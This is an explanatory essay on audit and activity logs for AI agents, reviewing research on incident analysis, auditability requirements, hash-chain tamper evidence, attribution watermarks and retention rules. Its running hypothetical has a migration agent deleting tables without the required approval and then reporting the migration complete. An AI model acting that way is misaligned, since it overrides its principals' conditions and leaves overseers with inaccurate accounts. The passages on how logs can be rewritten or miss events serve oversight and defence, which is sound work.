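*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defined activity logs as records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent, and suggested that both the deployer and the companies whose tools the agent uses could keep them. The deployer's log is better for finding out how a tool affected the agent's behavior, while the tool provider's is better for finding out what the tool did. In the migration, the database server could have recorded the delete command even if the harness had failed to log it. The paper also noted that investigators may have to combine the logs of several agents if one continues another's work.

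*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines what an investigator needs to find the cause of an incident. It draws on fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the final mistake back to the organization's practices. It groups causes into three kinds: system factors, which come from the agent's training and design; contextual factors, which come from its task, tools and information; and cognitive errors, which come from flaws in how it observes, understands, decides or acts.

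Here is how the framework might apply to the migration:

| Kind of cause | Possible explanation | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The harness's instructions for summaries didn't ask for prohibitions | Harness code and summary instructions |
| Contextual factor | The memory and summary in the third session lacked Keller's condition | The full request for the delete command |
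| Cognitive error | The model took a matching row count as Keller's confirmation | The hidden reasoning |

System and contextual factors can both lead to an agent's cognitive error, so more than one explanation of the error could be true. Ezell and colleagues recommend that investigators be able to obtain activity logs, information about the agent's tools, system documentation, and access to the system. Developers and deployers would keep the more sensitive material and release it to investigators on request. With access to the system, an investigator could restore the agent's state and run it again, which documents alone do not allow.

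Existing incident databases rarely include an agent's reasoning because they are voluntary and rely mostly on public information. Ezell and colleagues also criticize a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It called for a root-cause analysis of serious incidents, but the EU had not explained what information the analysis should use.

### When a missing field makes a rule undecidable

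Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the verdict that an auditor has to reach and ask what the log must contain to support it. They identify five requirements, which they call dimensions:

| Dimension | The auditor's question | What the migration log would need |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The delete command, its arguments and its result |
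| Lifecycle coverage | In what circumstances? | Any retries, blocked attempts, approvals and handoffs |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply with the rules? | Every field that the rule about deletion depends on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The chain from the engineer through the agent to the database tool |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

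A log can include every action and still fail the first requirement. If it lists 200 database calls without their arguments or results, the auditor knows how many calls the agent made but not which one deleted the tables. Nian and colleagues therefore use separate measures for the share of actions the log includes and the share of necessary fields it preserves for each action.

They apply the same idea to compliance with rules. For example, one rule is that the agent may delete the source tables only after Marta Keller has approved. To check whether the agent complied, an auditor needs the command, the tables, the time of the deletion, the name of the approver and the time of the approval. If the harness records approvals only as "approved: yes", the auditor can't tell whether Keller or the engineer gave the approval. Compliance is then undecidable, and more entries in the same format would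 not change that.

In symbols, an auditor can decide a rule only if

R ⊆ L₁ ∪ L₂ ∪ … ∪ Lₙ

where R is the set of fields the rule requires and Lᵢ is the set of fields the log preserves about relevant step i. Nian and colleagues admit that this is "not a deep result", since it follows almost directly from what it means for a field to be required. The condition is also not sufficient, because the approver's name might be in the log for a different deletion. But it gives companies a cheap test. Before running an agent, they can write down each rule, list the fields it needs and check that the log format includes them.

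The test works for rules that software can check mechanically, such as "Keller must approve before any deletion" if the harness has an approval button. If Keller instead replied "looks fine so far" by email, someone would have to judge whether that was approval. Nian and colleagues leave rules that depend on meaning as an open problem.

Nian and colleagues have only indirect evidence that current agents would fail such audits. A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, most of them tools that accepted unchecked input from the model. They argue that projects with these basic faults are unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. That is plausible, but a project can check its inputs carelessly and still record every call. Nian and colleagues also haven't fully audited a working system using all five dimensions.

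### What a hash chain can detect

An auditor also needs to know whether anyone has changed the log. Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering in four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At the second, the log is append-only, which prevents deletion and reordering. At the third, a hash chain links the entries so that changing one invalidates the links after it. At the highest, a digital signature lets an outsider verify the record without trusting the system that produced it.

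In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry's own content and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

where eₙ is the content of entry n and H is the hash function. Here is a chain of three entries from the migration, with short invented hashes in place of real ones:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, row counts match | None | 3f9a |
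| 2 | 14:05, source tables deleted, no approval | 3f9a | b71c |
| 3 | 14:06, agent reports that the migration is complete | b71c | 08e4 |

Suppose an employee later changes "no approval" in the second entry to "approved by Marta Keller". The hash of that entry becomes, say, 5d20, but the third entry still contains b71c, so a checking program finds the mismatch. The program would also detect the deletion of the second entry, because the hash in the third would match no remaining entry.

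The employee could avoid both problems by recalculating every later hash. The new chain would be consistent, but it would no longer end in 08e4. An auditor could detect the change only with a copy of that final hash kept where the employee couldn't alter it. The copy would also reveal if someone had deleted the last entry, because the two remaining entries would still form a valid chain without it. A signature helps if the employee doesn't have the signing key, but a company that holds the key and wants to deceive the auditor can rewrite the log and sign it again.

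Signing a log protects it only from that point on. If the company had signed the migration log after discovering the loss, the signature would not have shown whether the log had been changed during the previous five weeks.

A hash chain can't show that the harness recorded everything. Suppose the agent had emailed Keller at 14:03, received the reply "not yet", and deleted the tables anyway. If the harness didn't log email, the chain would contain the same three entries and hashes, and every check would pass. The chain also can't show whether an entry was true when the harness wrote it.

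The best way to find a missing event is to compare the log with a record that someone else keeps. The mail server would have a copy of Keller's reply, and the database server might show a command that the harness did not log. Nian and colleagues suggest having the software mark the start and end of each phase of a run, so that a phase with no entries looks different from one that never happened. This works only for phases that the developers thought to mark.

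Nian and colleagues also describe a fallback for when logs are lost. The software uses a secret key to slightly bias the model's choice of words, so an auditor can later work out which of several agents wrote each part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, this identified the right agent for about 82 to 87% of tokens. An auditor could use it to show that the migration agent wrote a particular message, but not to recover which instructions were in its context at the time.

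Checking and recording each action need not slow an agent much. Aegis, a program by some of the same researchers, intercepts each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median delay, 200 tool calls would add less than two seconds.

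The 8.3 milliseconds cover extracting the text of the call, sending it to the checking service and back, classifying it and applying the company's rules. Aegis also chains and signs its records, but the published breakdown doesn't list the time this takes. Waiting for a person to approve a call would add far more time. A company can't use the figure to estimate the overhead of saving the model's full context, because Aegis records tool calls.

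### Action logs or full state

Nian and colleagues limit an audit to policy-relevant actions, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and handoffs to other agents, and exclude "every latent model state". A log of these actions is much easier to require by law because companies can produce it without help from the model's provider, software can check it against rules, and no one has to preserve the model's weights.

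These records would also be enough for many disputes. If a customer sued over the lost tables, the court would need to know that the company's agent had deleted them, who had started the agent and whether Keller had approved. The company would probably be answerable to the customer whatever the model's reasoning contained. Nian and colleagues add that many failures come from tools, permissions and approvals, so better-behaved models would not remove the need for these records.

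Action logs can expose less personal data than a full record of the context, but reconstructing an action requires the tool's output, which can itself contain customers' details. Omitting that output protects those customers but makes the action harder to reconstruct. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with data-protection law and don't claim to have resolved it.

The larger weakness is that investigators often can't tell from an action log why the agent acted. In the migration example, the summary might have dropped the engineer's condition, or the condition might have been in the context and the model ignored it. In both cases the action log would show a row count, a deletion and no approval, which is enough to prove that the agent broke the rule. But the company should repair its summaries in the first case and stop trusting the model with this kind of work in the second.

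Both happened in the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, and a list of deletions would not distinguish between them. Ezell and colleagues have good grounds for wanting the agent's reasoning logged as well as its actions, since a misunderstood request may leave no trace anywhere else.

Answering questions about objectives can require preserving still more. If the condition was in the context and the model ignored it, the company may want to know whether the model tends to do this. To find out, it would need to run the model repeatedly from the restored state, and it would need the weights to read the model's internal activity. A law that required every company to preserve all of this for every run would be expensive and would create large stores of private data, even though companies will need it for few runs.

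A more sensible rule would set different retention periods for different records. Companies could keep action logs for years and the full context for a few months, with a longer period for any run that deleted data, spent money or affected someone's rights. That longer period would have to cover every session that contributed to the action, because in the migration the condition had disappeared before the third session began. Model providers could keep the weights and release them only if an investigation required it.
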